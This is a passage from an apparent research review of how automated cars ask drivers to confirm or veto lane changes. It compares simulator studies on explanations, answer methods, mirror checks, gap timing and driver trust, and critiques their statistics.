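Passengers' gaze in the virtual-reality rides also fits the persuasion account. Omeiza and colleagues compared each passenger's gaze with that of a researcher who kept watching the lane ahead and the road users mentioned in the explanations. Passengers' gaze differed most from the researcher's when the explanations were specific and mostly correct, and least when half of them were wrong. One passenger wrote that they wanted to look at the buildings but had to keep checking the car's decisions. The explanations were spoken, so passengers didn't need to look away to read them. Good explanations seem to have let people relax, which was harmless for passengers but would be a problem for a driver about to approve a lane change. The comparison is rough because each ride took a different route and the reference was a single person.

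People in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues became much less willing to rely on the car as soon as its explanation contradicted what they could see. An explanation is therefore most likely to wrongly persuade a driver when it is true but irrelevant to the danger, such as a report of slow traffic ahead when a fast car is approaching from behind in the next lane.

The evidence for distraction is weaker, at least for short messages. In the braking experiment, the students who heard the longest message drove best. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study of 64 drivers in a Level 3 car, compares a basic display with an explanatory one when drivers had to take over. The explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time for planned or unplanned takeovers. If it had distracted drivers, their steering should have been worse,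 but they steered more steadily, with 46% less variation in sideways speed and 58% less in steering angle.

Trust and perceived safety were also more than 1.4 standard deviations higher with the explanatory display. According to the dataset's description, the display may have calibrated trust, but higher ratings alone can't show that. The description also omits the content of the explanations, so readers can't tell whether the reasons, the timing or simply a better display made the difference.

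Taylor and colleagues tested message length more directly. Thirty drivers in a simulated Level 3 car heard either the full explanation at once or a short message that they could follow up by saying "more information". Takeover time was practically the same with both, but they measured it only from the end of the words "please take over", which excluded any time spent listening before that. Drivers took longer to take over when a third of the information was wrong (2.45 seconds) than when all of it was right (1.54 seconds), perhaps because they stopped to check.

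These results come mostly from spoken messages or from drivers who already knew they had to act. Text on the dashboard may be more distracting because the driver also has to look at it. Ayoub and Zhou's tables were mentally demanding, which suggests that a dense display could still interfere with a decision that has to be made in six seconds. Awareness dropped when Wang and colleagues added the planned path to the boxes. This may be a milder form of the same interference, since both were in the driver's forward view and competed for attention there.

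The first message probably has to include whatever the driver needs to judge the lane change, even if the car offers more information on request. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, 9 of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and only 3 asked in more than four events.

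## How the request is made and what silence means

Depending on the car, a driver may answer the request by pressing a button, tapping a touch screen, speaking, pushing the indicator stalk or glancing at the mirror. These methods differ in how long they take, how easily a driver can answer by mistake, and whether they make the driver look at the lane the car is about to enter.

### Ways of answering

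Walch, Sieber and colleagues compared answering a car by touch and by voice in a driving simulator at Ulm University in Germany (*Towards Cooperative Driving*, 2016). Their 32 drivers watched film trailers while the car drove itself towards a broken-down vehicle. The car then interrupted the film and asked what to do, with options such as turning off before the obstacle, passing it or handing over control. Drivers took a median of 10.4 seconds to answer by touch and 11.9 seconds by voice. The voice figure is approximate because an experimenter entered the spoken answers, which added the experimenter's reaction time but avoided the errors a real speech recogniser would make.

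Seventeen drivers preferred voice and twelve preferred touch. Four of those who liked voice said it let them keep their eyes on the road. Several who liked touch distrusted speech recognition, even though it had never misheard them.

Both times are long because the car read its message aloud and offered two or three options. In a later experiment at Ulm, drivers who were asked only "Would you like to overtake?" approved after about 2.5 seconds on average. The two tasks differed in other ways too, but shortening the question probably saves more time than switching from voice to touch. A spoken request, like the one Du and colleagues used, also takes time to hear.

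Drivers can give more detailed answers than yes or no. In *ORIAS* (2021), by Colley, Askari and colleagues, 20 drivers of a simulated car had to identify an object it had not recognised or choose its next action, and they mostly answered correctly. But each extra option takes time to read, and a lane change usually needs only one option.

A quick answer may also come at the wrong moment. In *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017) tested two safeguards with 18 participants, who approved overtaking manoeuvres and merges at a junction. With the simplest screen, one tap started the manoeuvre. The first safeguard was a two-step screen that asked whether to plan the manoeuvre, then showed a button labelled "lane free". The second locked the button for 3.5 to 6 seconds.

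Participants approved at the wrong moment four times with one tap, twice with the locked button and never with the two-step screen. Two of these mistakes ended in head-on collisions, because the simulated car had no safety features switched on. But each screen was used in only 54 drives. If all three were equally prone to error, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the six mistakes happened with the two-step screen, so the result only suggests that this screen is less prone to error.

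The wording of the second step may have helped, since a driver who taps "lane free" is stating a fact about the road, while one who taps "overtake now" is only expressing a wish. Participants rated workload and usability about the same for all three screens, although 15 of the 18 found the single tap the most self-explanatory. The counts don't separate accidental taps from bad judgements. A second tap catches an accidental one, but it corrects a bad judgement only if the driver looks again before making it.

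Another disadvantage of touch screens is that drivers can't check the mirror while they are looking for a button. Walch and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which people who selected manoeuvres on a touch screen looked at it longer and more often than they looked at ordinary controls.

Some cars on sale start an automated lane change without input on a screen. According to Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, some do so when the driver uses the turn signal, others when the driver looks in the side mirror, and others without any action by the driver. Drivers can find an indicator stalk by touch, and pushing it also specifies a direction. Only the mirror glance involves looking towards the lane, but drivers look in mirrors for many reasons, and a car could mistake an idle glance for confirmation.

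| Answer | Speed | Mistaken approvals | Does it make the driver look at the lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical button | 36 of 40 Tsukuba drivers pressed yes within 6 seconds | Possible if the same button means no in another design | No; 11 of those 36 didn't check the mirror |
| Touch screen, one tap | About 2.5 seconds for one short question | 4 in 54 drives | No, and the driver has to find the button |
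| Touch screen, two steps | Not reported | 0 in 54 drives | Perhaps, if it asks whether the lane is free |
| Voice | About 1.5 seconds slower than touch | Depend on the speech recogniser | No, but it leaves the eyes free |
| Indicator stalk | Not tested in these experiments | Unlikely to be for the wrong direction | No |
| Glance at the mirror | Not tested in these experiments | Possible if the driver looks for another reason | Yes |

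### Approving and cancelling an overtaking manoeuvre

Drivers need a way to cancel a lane change they approved too early. In *Click or Hold*, Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018) compared two touch-screen designs with 16 drivers. In one, the driver tapped to approve and tapped again to cancel. In the other, the driver held the button down until the car had reached the other lane, and letting go cancelled the manoeuvre. Drivers rated the usability of tapping at 91.6 out of 100 and holding at 84.5.

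In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) then tested both designs with 32 drivers and added oncoming traffic. The speeds, distraction task and payment match those of the 2018 experiment so closely that that experiment's 16 drivers may be among the 32.

The simulated car drove itself on a two-lane country road at 100 km/h and came up behind a car travelling at 70 km/h. The slower car blocked the automated car's sensors, so the automated car followed 18 metres behind and asked the driver whether to overtake. Until then, the driver had been doing a memory task on the same touch screen, matching letters to ones shown a step or two earlier. The first 12 times the car asked, the opposite lane was clear. The thirteenth time, without warning, a car was approaching at 100 km/h from about 246 metres away.

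The two cars were closing at 170 km/h, or 47 metres per second, so they would meet in about 5 seconds. A driver who answered after the usual 2.5 seconds would approve when the oncoming car was about 130 metres away and less than 3 seconds from meeting theirs. Moving into the opposite lane took 2 to 3 seconds.

Only 8 of the 32 drivers waited until the other car had passed. The automation had to cancel the manoeuvre for 20 drivers (62.5%), and it had to do so twice for six of the drivers who tapped. This rate is weak evidence about real roads, because Walch and colleagues had made the car follow closely to restrict the view, and drivers had learned from the previous 12 requests to expect a clear lane. Some may also have realised that the automation would prevent a crash and kept approving the manoeuvre until it went ahead. One driver admitted to pressing the button "too thoughtless".

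Drivers also paid little attention to the traffic behind them, although a car followed them throughout. When there was oncoming traffic, only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before answering. Even without oncoming traffic, the median driver averaged only 65 milliseconds per request looking in that mirror. The analysis counted only looks of at least 100 milliseconds, so for many requests, drivers can't have looked in the mirror even that long.

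This result is more worrying for motorways than the missed oncoming car, because danger on a motorway usually comes from behind. However, motorway drivers have no oncoming car to distract them, and the drivers at Ulm had little reason to keep checking because nobody overtook them.

Walch and colleagues suggest that the car should track the driver's eyes and reject a confirmation from a driver who hasn't checked the traffic. This would require a reliable eye tracker. Theirs lost so much data from 5 of the 32 drivers that those drivers had to be left out of this comparison, and a real car would need a rule for handling answers from such drivers.

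Holding the button seemed to make cancelling much faster. Five drivers cancelled by letting go, after a median of 120 milliseconds, while three who had to tap again took a median of 2,040 milliseconds. The oncoming car was 164 metres away when the first group let go and 92 metres away when the second tapped. Walch and colleagues therefore recommend holding.

However, people normally take longer than 120 milliseconds to react to something they see. Walch and colleagues had already removed four other cancellations, in which the touch screen appeared to lose contact with a finger after about 150 milliseconds and no oncoming car was present. At least three of the five remaining cancellations were even quicker, so they may have had the same cause. One driver did describe being startled and lifting a finger by reflex, which shows how the design could work. But the evidence for the speed advantage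 comes from very few cases, and a faulty screen may have caused some of them. A bumpy road could also shake a driver's finger off the button and cancel a good manoeuvre.

### The Tsukuba experiment

Drivers in the Ulm study could withdraw their confirmation, but the car never acted unless they had given it. Muslim and colleagues tested what happens when a car acts without confirmation. Twenty men and twenty women aged 22 to 69 drove in a moving simulator. Each completed four drives of nine or ten minutes on the same day, one with each design, in an order that varied between drivers. After about five minutes of automated driving at 60 km/h, the car came up behind the slow queue.

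All four designs slowed the car to 20 km/h and displayed a notice about the traffic, and the driver could take the wheel at any time. They differed in what followed:

- The baseline design kept the notice on the display and stayed behind the queue.
- The advice design showed the notice for 4 seconds and then recommended for 6 seconds that the driver take the wheel and change lane. If the driver did nothing, the car stayed behind the queue.
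- The confirmation design showed the notice for 4 seconds and then asked for permission for 6 seconds. If the driver pressed the button, the car changed lane. If the driver did nothing, it stayed behind the queue.
- The veto design showed the notice for 4 seconds and then announced for 6 seconds that it was going to change lane. If the driver pressed the button, the car stayed behind the queue. If the driver did nothing, it changed lane.

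| | Baseline | Advice | Confirmation | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who pressed the button | No button | No button | 36 (yes) | 15 (no) |
| Lane changes by the car | None possible | None possible | 36 | 25 |
| Lane changes by the driver | 34 | 37 | 2 | 9 |
| Drivers who stayed in the slow lane | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean time headway to cars in the next lane | 1.12 s | 0.83 s | 0.47 s | 0.55 s |

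Fewer drivers let the lane change go ahead in the veto design, where silence meant yes, than in the confirmation design, where they had to press yes (25 compared with 36). One might expect the opposite, because people often go along with whatever happens by default. All 25 drivers who allowed the lane change in the veto design had also pressed yes in the confirmation design. The other 11 who pressed yes stopped the lane change when the car was going to act by itself, and nobody did the reverse. If both designs were equally acceptable, a split as uneven as 11 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 1,000 experiments.

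Most of the drivers who objected still wanted to leave the queue. Twelve of the 15 took the wheel straight after pressing the button, and nine of them then changed lane themselves. Drivers told the researchers that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing, so some may have objected to gain time.

Others may have pressed the button by mistake. The same button approved a lane change in the confirmation design and cancelled it in the veto design, and every driver used both designs within two hours. The researchers explained each design before its drive, but a driver who pressed out of habit in the veto design would have cancelled a lane change they wanted. This could explain why nine drivers pressed the button and then changed lane by hand, although they may simply have preferred to do it themselves.

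A driver may also object because they can't see what the car's sensors detect. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, tested another veto design, in which a car overtook slower vehicles in fog unless the driver pressed the brake pedal. The car's simulated radar worked through the fog, but the driver could see only 50 metres. Some of the 28 drivers had a map that showed oncoming cars before they came out of the fog, so the drivers could check whether the map was right. These drivers rejected fewer overtaking manoeuvres and trusted the car more than drivers who had a map but no oncoming cars to check it against.

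Trust was lower with a map that drivers could not check than with no map. However, each of the four groups had only seven drivers, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. Drivers who could check the map also met different traffic from those who could not, so they may have been reacting partly to the traffic. The car could handle the fog safely, so the brake pedal mostly let drivers stop a manoeuvre that was safe.

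### Who is silent

In the Tsukuba experiment, drivers who let the veto design change lanes had usually been keeping track of the traffic. But a silent driver may also have missed the message, still be undecided when the time runs out, or be asleep. Four of the 40 drivers fell asleep during automated driving, although no drive lasted longer than ten minutes. Muslim and colleagues don't report which designs those four were using.

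When the driver is asleep, a car with the veto design moves into faster traffic although nobody has checked the lane. No harm results if the software has measured the gap correctly, but if it has failed to detect a car, a sleeping driver cannot stop the change. A car that requires confirmation therefore loses some time whenever the driver fails to answer, while the veto design usually does little harm but could do a great deal in the rare case that the software misses a car.

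But drivers did not always check their mirror before confirming a lane change. Everyone who changed lane manually first checked the right-hand mirror, on the side of the passing lane, for at least two seconds. In the confirmation design, 11 of the 36 drivers who pressed yes had not checked it (31%). In the veto design, 6 of the 25 who let the car proceed had not (24%). With so few drivers, this difference is too small to show which design led more of them to check. The drivers who vetoed the lane change may also have been more careful than average, leaving less careful drivers among the 25.

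Preparing to steer seems to prompt drivers to look in the mirror more than preparing to press a button does. Drivers who didn't look may have assumed that the car had already checked the lane (automation bias), or judged from the view ahead that traffic was light. Either way, the confirmations from nearly a third of the drivers added no new information about the traffic behind.

The missed mirror checks are more striking because drivers spent less time looking away from the road and mirrors in the confirmation and veto designs than in the other two. Paying more attention over a whole drive did not ensure that drivers looked in the right direction before the lane change. Drivers also seemed unaware of these differences, since they rated their own attention about the same in all four designs.

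### Headways and claims about trust

No driver crashed, but mean time headways were short in every design, and shortest when the car changed lane itself. Muslim and colleagues compare them with a recommended headway of 3 seconds and call headways below 1 second potentially critical. They report no significance test for headway, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the 0.65-second difference between the baseline and confirmation designs is too large to be chance, while the 0.08-second difference between confirmation and veto could easily be chance.

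These averages are hard to interpret as a measure of danger because they do not show whether the nearest car was ahead or behind. Pulling out half a second behind a car that is moving away is much safer than pulling out half a second in front of one that is closing in. With one car every 10 seconds in the next lane, a lane change at a random moment would be 2.5 seconds from the nearest car on average. Averages of around half a second suggest that the lane changes were not randomly timed. Drivers may have waited for a car to pass and approved the change just after it.

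Another possibility is that the software didn't wait for a gap. As Muslim and colleagues describe the algorithm, the car changes lane once the driver presses yes or, in the veto design, once the six seconds run out. They don't mention a second check of the lane. The software may have made one anyway, but if it didn't, the short headways are unsurprising. Drivers said they liked choosing the moment in the confirmation design, but the headways were no larger than with the veto design's fixed countdown.

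Lane changes took significantly longer to begin in the veto design than in the confirmation design, but in the veto design the car had to wait for a countdown to finish. Steering angles were smaller when the car changed lanes than when drivers did. They did not differ significantly between confirmation and veto, because the software steered in both.

According to the summary of the experiment, drivers trusted and accepted the confirmation design more than the veto design, but the reported tests don't support this. The significant differences in trust were between the veto design and the baseline and advice designs, neither of which could change lanes by itself. Muslim and colleagues list no significant difference in trust between confirmation and veto, and state that there was none in acceptance. Drivers did rate confirmation slightly higher on every question, so the claim may still be true.

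The analysis may also have missed a real difference. Every driver tried all four designs, so the best test compares each driver's ratings with one another. With 40 drivers and four designs, such an analysis of variance has 117 degrees of freedom for error, which measure how much independent information is available for estimating random variation. Muslim and colleagues report 156 or 159. Treating the 160 drives as the work of 160 different people would give 156. If the software did this, it ignored that some people rate everything highly, and the test could easily have missed a small but consistent preference for confirmation.

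Other numbers in the report contain errors. Muslim and colleagues tested whether drivers made more manual lane changes when the car gave advice (37) than with the baseline design (34). They give a p-value of 0.61 and a chi-square value, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, of 10.1. A chi-square of 10.1 would have a p-value of about 0.0015, which is highly significant. Recalculating the simple test from the counts gives a chi-square of 1.1 and a p-value of 0.29. The counts are therefore consistent with the conclusion that there was no significant difference, and the printed chi-square value is probably the mistake.

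The fuel-use analysis also refers to 89 manual lane changes, but the table of drivers' reactions adds up to 82. These errors don't affect the counts of who pressed the button, which agree with each other, but they are a reason to put less weight on results that readers can't recalculate.

### One experiment or two

*Design and evaluation of cooperative human–machine interface for changing lanes* (Muslim, Kiu Leung and Itoh, 2022) had already described an experiment with 40 drivers, the same four designs, the same kind of queue on a two-lane highway and the same six-second limit. Headways were also shorter in the confirmation and veto designs. Muslim and Itoh co-wrote both papers, and the "Chokiu Eung" credited in 2024 is probably the Cho Kiu Leung of 2022.

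The two papers almost certainly report on the same 40 drivers. Separate groups are possible, but until someone confirms that, the evidence amounts to 40 drivers, not 80. *Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of Sharing Decision and Control in Automated Driving* (Muslim, Liang and Itoh, 2020) reports a simulator experiment with a similar design, which may include some of the same people.

The 2022 paper also makes a more cautious claim about trust. According to its summary, drivers trusted the baseline and advice designs more than the confirmation and veto designs. It does not report that they trusted confirmation more than veto. If the drivers are the same, the later claim is a new interpretation of the same data and doesn't count as a second finding.

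### How long a gap lasts

The six-second limit affects more than the driver's comfort, because the traffic keeps moving while the driver decides. If cars in the next lane pass a fixed point every *h* seconds at speed *v*, they overtake a slower car travelling at speed *u* every

*h* × *v* / (*v* − *u*)

seconds. For the Tsukuba scene the formula gives 15 seconds, of which a six-second answer takes up 40%. The four-second notice before the request brings the total to ten seconds, or two thirds of the interval, although the car does not need to have chosen a gap when the notice appears.

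The car can't use the whole 15 seconds, because it has to speed up before the next car reaches it. Suppose it accelerates at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared from the moment it begins to change lane. It needs 7.4 seconds to get from 20 to 60 km/h, and the next car gains 41 metres in that time. Leaving the recommended 3-second headway at 60 km/h takes another 50 metres, so the lane change has to start while the next car is at least 91 metres behind.

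Cars driving 10 seconds apart at 60 km/h are 167 metres apart. Just after one passes, the next is that far back and closing at 11 metres per second, so it reaches the 91-metre limit after about 6.8 seconds. For the rest of the 15 seconds, a lane change would leave too little space.

The table applies this to a car that asks at a random moment when the gap is large enough. The calculation assumes that the driver doesn't time the answer to the traffic.

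| Time between cars in the next lane | How often a car overtakes | How long each gap is large enough | Still large enough after 2.5 seconds | Still large enough after 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | Every 30 s | 21.8 s | 89% | 72% |
| 15 s | Every 22.5 s | 14.3 s | 83% | 58% |
| 10 s (Tsukuba) | Every 15 s | 6.8 s | 63% | 12% |
| 7 s | Every 10.5 s | 2.3 s | 0% | 0% |
| 5 s | Every 7.5 s | Never | – | – |

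Harder acceleration or a shorter headway would make these figures less severe, and real traffic is less regular. But even in the light traffic at Tsukuba, a gap that is large enough when the request appears will usually be too small if the driver takes six seconds to answer. A car that changed lanes on the driver's approval without rechecking the gap would often pull out too close in front of another vehicle.

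With a shorter time limit, the gap would be less likely to have changed by the time the driver answers, but drivers would also have less time to look. The Tsukuba drivers already found six seconds too short to decide whether to cancel, and the international rules for cars with this kind of assistance require that drivers have enough time to confirm. A better solution is to treat a yes as permission to change lane when it is safe. The car then checks the lane again and either changes lane or waits for the next gap.

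If the car waits too long after the driver agrees to a lane change, the driver's mirror check may be out of date. Another car could have come up from behind 20 seconds later, so the driver's consent would still stand without a current check of the gap. The permission should therefore expire after a few seconds, and the car should ask again if it still needs to change lanes. In busy traffic, this could mean several requests before a single lane change, each giving the driver another chance to press yes without looking.

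## Whether being asked makes drivers trust the car more

A car that asks before changing lanes gives its driver some control over the maneuver, which could raise trust. Asking may also give the impression that the car can't decide for itself, which could lower trust. The experiments have produced conflicting results about which effect is stronger.

### Reasons for trust to rise or fall

Du and colleagues expected drivers to trust the car more if it asked permission before changing lanes. They based this on uncertainty reduction theory, which began as an account of how strangers get to know each other. According to the theory, people trust someone less when they can't predict what that person will do, and they look for information to reduce the uncertainty. A driver who has just approved a lane change expects it, so it is unlikely to startle them.

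However, a driver who approves a lane change knows what the car will do but may still doubt whether it has measured the gap correctly. Drivers can also be unsure of their own judgement. *Building Driver's Trust in Lane Change Assistance Systems* (Yan, Eilers and colleagues, 2017) studied this second kind of uncertainty in a simulator, comparing an assistance system that adapted its information to how uncertain the driver was with three that did not adapt. All four shortened reaction times compared with unassisted driving, and drivers trusted the adaptive one most. A car that asks before every lane change, whether or not the driver is in doubt, may miss some of this benefit.

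Feeling in control may also matter in itself. Sense of agency is the feeling of starting and controlling an action oneself. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this feeling declined as automation increased. Confirmation might restore some of it, although drivers who approve a lane change that the car proposed may not feel that they started it. In the paper's own simulator experiment, 24 drivers had to correct an automated system that was steering towards a motorcyclist. Their comments suggested that they felt less meaningful control when the system's intentions differed from theirs or the steering wheel resisted them. A car that asks first and then pulls out more abruptly than the driver expected could have a similar effect.

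A request also lets the driver check the car's proposed lane changes against the traffic. If the driver does check and the proposals are repeatedly sensible, trust grows for a good reason.

However, a request can make the car seem less capable, since a competent driver rarely asks a passenger whether to change lanes. It also interrupts whatever the driver was doing, and the driver must decide within a few seconds.

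### The Michigan experiment

Du and colleagues tested these predictions at the University of Michigan with 32 people, whose average age was 27. Each person sat in a stationary Nissan Versa surrounded by screens and took four drives of six to eight minutes, one with each design, in an order that varied between people. Three unexpected events happened on each drive. The designs differed in what the car said about them:

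- The car gave no explanation.
- The car explained its action aloud 7 seconds before acting.
- The car explained its action within 1 second after acting.
- The car gave an explanation and, 7 seconds later, asked for permission. The driver answered aloud, and the car did not act if the driver refused.

After each drive, people rated the car from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence, predictability and reliability, which together made up the trust rating. They also rated their preference for the car, their anxiety and their workload. At the end, they ranked the four designs from most to least trusted. Du and colleagues measured only attitudes, not how often people said yes.

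| Comparison | Trust ratings | Trust rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation before and no explanation | Before higher (p = 0.013) | Before higher (p < 0.001) |
| Explanation before and explanation after | Before higher (p = 0.018) | Before higher (p < 0.001) |
| Explanation before and permission | Before higher (p = 0.04) | No significant difference (p = 0.308) |
| Permission and no explanation | No significant difference | Permission higher (p < 0.001) |
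| Permission and explanation after | No significant difference | Permission higher (p < 0.001) |

Du and colleagues conclude there was little evidence that giving people more control mattered, but people in their study rated their trust in the car lower when it asked for permission than when it simply explained what it was about to do.

People also preferred the car that explained first over the one that asked (p = 0.031), but this is hardly a separate finding, because the trust and preference questionnaires both covered reliability and dependability, and their scores had a correlation of 0.78.

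Du and colleagues suggest that the request made the car seem less capable or that answering it was a burden. The first suggestion has some direct support, because people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the car that explained first (p = 0.041), though "intelligent" was only one of eight adjectives in the preference questionnaire. The second has less support. Workload averaged only 3.5 out of 20 across all the drives, and although it was somewhat higher when the car asked for permission, neither workload (p = 0.09) nor anxiety (p = 0.67) differed significantly among the four designs. With 32 people, a comparison of two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a small increase in workload.

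It is also unclear whether the rating differences are statistically significant. Du and colleagues corrected for the six pairwise comparisons among the four designs with the Bonferroni method, which either multiplies each p-value by six or lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. If they had already multiplied the p-values in the table, as their statistics program usually does, the differences remain significant. If they had not, none of the three rating differences meets the stricter threshold. They did not multiply every p-value, because the 0.308 reported for the rankings is the uncorrected value for its test statistic. Either way, the drop in ratings when the car asked for permission was moderate, roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations of the change in each person's score, and the large differences in rankings remain significant after any correction.

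### Explaining before or after acting

The timing of the explanation made a large difference to trust. When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for explanations given before and after the action, the average was not significantly higher than the rating for no explanation (p = 0.48). An announcement that the car has "changed lanes" comes too late to prepare anyone for the movement.

Earlier studies cited by Du and colleagues fit this pattern. Forster, Naujoks and Neukum (2017) found that people trusted a car more when it announced its actions in advance. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) found that explaining a takeover request afterwards helped people understand it but did not significantly raise their trust.

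A request for confirmation also gives the driver advance notice, which alone could explain any gain in trust over a car that gives no message. In the Michigan experiment, participants ranked being asked for permission far above getting no explanation, but they also ranked an advance explanation without a request far above it. Since both designs give advance notice, comparing them is the fair way to judge the request itself, which added nothing to the rankings and lowered the ratings.

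### Ratings against rankings

People answered different questions for the two measures of trust. Right after each drive, they rated how the car performed, for example whether it did its job properly and would respond the same way next time. For the ranking, they saw short descriptions of all four designs side by side, such as "Information provided before events with driver input requested". Du and colleagues then asked how much they had trusted the vehicle based on how it provided information. Someone could rank the design that asked permission highly because being consulted sounds like a good idea, even if that car had seemed slightly less capable on the road.

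Across all the drives, the correlation between ratings and rankings was only 0.20 in the expected direction. This is partly because rankings don't show that some people trust every car more than others do. Du and colleagues also suspect that people's idea of trust differed from the one in the questionnaire. If that idea included having a say, people would rank cars that asked permission higher without thinking that they drove better.

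### What the car asked about

Each design came with its own events, which makes both measures harder to interpret.

| Design | What happened on the drive |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The car took another route, slowed behind a swerving vehicle, and changed lane to avoid a police car on the shoulder |
| Explanation before | The car slowed behind an oversized vehicle, took another route, and stopped for a police car approaching from behind |
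| Explanation after | The car changed lane to avoid a police car on the shoulder, changed lane to avoid a stopped truck, and took another route |
| Permission | The car asked whether to pull over for a police car approaching from behind, take another route because of unclear lane markings, and slow down for a vehicle with its hazard lights on |

The car never asked for permission to change lanes. All three lane changes happened in the designs that ranked lowest, and one of them was a sudden response to a stopped truck. People may have trusted those designs less partly because of what happened on the road. Du and colleagues varied the order of the event types, but this doesn't remove the problem, because each event was always paired with the same design.

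The requests could also have made the car seem unintelligent, because some asked drivers to confirm obvious choices. American drivers already have to pull over for a police car with its siren on, and slowing down near hazard lights is obvious too. "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" is worse because it is the only message in the experiment that reveals a weakness in the car's perception. A car that gave the same reason without asking might have seemed just as unintelligent.

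A lane change out of a slow queue is different because it is often a matter of taste. Some drivers want to save two minutes and others would rather stay put, so even a very capable car has a reason to ask. Requests about lane changes therefore may not lower trust in the same way.

The approaching police car was the only event in both the advance-explanation and permission designs. Trust ratings for that event alone would have allowed a much cleaner comparison, but people rated each drive as a whole.

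### Why the Tongji result differs

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers trusted the car more when they could confirm lane changes. The Michigan ratings suggest the opposite, which several differences between the studies could explain.

One difference is the level of automation. Du and colleagues simulated a Level 4 car and told people that it could drive safely "entirely on its own" and that they would be unable to take the wheel. After that introduction, a request for permission suggests that the car is less capable than promised. The Tongji car was probably at Level 3 or below, where the driver still has a role and might expect the car to ask. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) also cites earlier research finding that people tend to report higher trust in lower-level automation.

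People can value control even in a car that isn't supposed to need them. Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gave 36 people three virtual-reality drives in a simulated Level 5 car. The versions with optional buttons for informing the car or intervening ranked above the version without them. Avgousti concludes that the buttons raised trust among people who liked them. This is weak evidence of an effect, because people who were already comfortable with automation trusted the car more and may also have liked the buttons more. Still, the ranking suggests that people don't mind having some control in a highly automated car, though they may mind if the car can't proceed until they answer.

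The studies also differ in whether people could compare designs. Each Tongji driver experienced only one, while everyone in Michigan tried all four and could notice that another version of the car acted without asking. This contrast could explain the lower ratings, but it does not fit the rankings, in which drivers compared the designs directly and ranked asking permission equally with explaining in advance. The Tsukuba drivers also tried every design, and Muslim and colleagues concluded that they trusted the car more with confirmation than with veto, although the reported tests did not support this.

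Whether the two studies disagree also depends on which Tongji group had lower trust, which is unclear from the abstract. If it was the indicator-only group, the Michigan rankings are consistent with the Tongji result and the ratings show no significant difference. If it was the explanation-only group, the rankings show no difference and the ratings contradict the Tongji result. That contradiction is the only outright conflict among the four comparisons, and it rests on a p-value of 0.04.

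The trust questionnaires may explain some of the remaining difference between the results. If Zhang and colleagues asked about feeling safe or in control, their questionnaire would have measured the same thing as the Michigan rankings. Chance is also a serious possibility, because one study had ten drivers per group and the other used a doubtful correction. But the manoeuvres are probably the most important difference, since only one of the experiments asked drivers to confirm lane changes. A useful next experiment would show the same lane changes in every design and compare an advance explanation alone with an advance explanation plus a request for confirmation.

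### Tesla drivers

There is little evidence from real roads so far. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system. They searched the transcripts for passages where driving words such as "lane" and "change" appeared near words such as "trust" and "safe". Four passages expressed trust in the car's lane changes. The paper quotes two of these, one of which is about confirmation.

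That driver used to drive a certain stretch of road manually because the car often chose the wrong lane. According to Suryana and colleagues, the driver's trust began to build after an update made the car ask for confirmation and the trips went smoothly. They attribute this to the driver being able to see where the car was about to go and having a chance to confirm it.

The driver's account suggests that trust came before confirmation: "by then I gained some confidence in the lane changing". The driver let the car propose lane changes, and confirmed them, only after that. Confirming lane changes may have strengthened the existing trust, or that trust may have made the driver willing to use confirmation.

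The same driver still didn't trust the car to join a highway, because it would start to merge when the gap was small. Smooth lane changes had not made this driver trust the car's judgement of gaps in general, which was appropriate if that judgement was poor.

Other drivers felt safe for reasons that had little to do with the car's abilities. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking, and felt "very safe" as a result. Another braked manually whenever the car was slow to stop and had never felt unsafe. A third driver, however, trusted the car's lane changes and didn't want to be bothered with them, and would presumably find a request for confirmation a nuisance. Suryana and colleagues drew on volunteers from a test programme who had responded on social media, so these drivers may be more enthusiastic about automation than most.

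### Confidence in the car or comfort at being able to refuse

The drivers who felt safe because they could override the car were confident in their own ability to step in, though a questionnaire could easily record this as trust in the car. Lee and See define trust as applying to situations in which a person is vulnerable, and a driver who can refuse a lane change is less vulnerable. Confirmation may therefore make drivers more comfortable by reducing how much they have to trust the car.

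People can also want control over a car they trust. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 people pictures online of an automated car on a highway and on a suburban street, and asked what they would do as the driver. In a preliminary analysis, people who trusted the car more tended to accept more automation (a correlation of 0.58). Trust on the highway also predicted trust on the street (0.58), but the amount of automation people accepted in one place did not predict the amount they accepted in the other (a correlation of almost zero). A driver who refuses one lane change may therefore trust the car about as much as a driver who approves it. Of the 14 people who commented, one felt safe but preferred to handle the situation personally, and another thought the car was doing its job but would be happier with the option to take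 over.

*Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a 2022 survey in which drivers overwhelmingly preferred to start automated lane changes themselves rather than let the car do it. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,010 adults, according to *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability*. This is good evidence that people want a say, but surveys of what people want do not separate confidence from comfort. People could want a say because they distrust the car, enjoy driving, or don't always want to change lane. A driver-confirmed lane change also falls between the two options, since the car proposes it and the driver decides.

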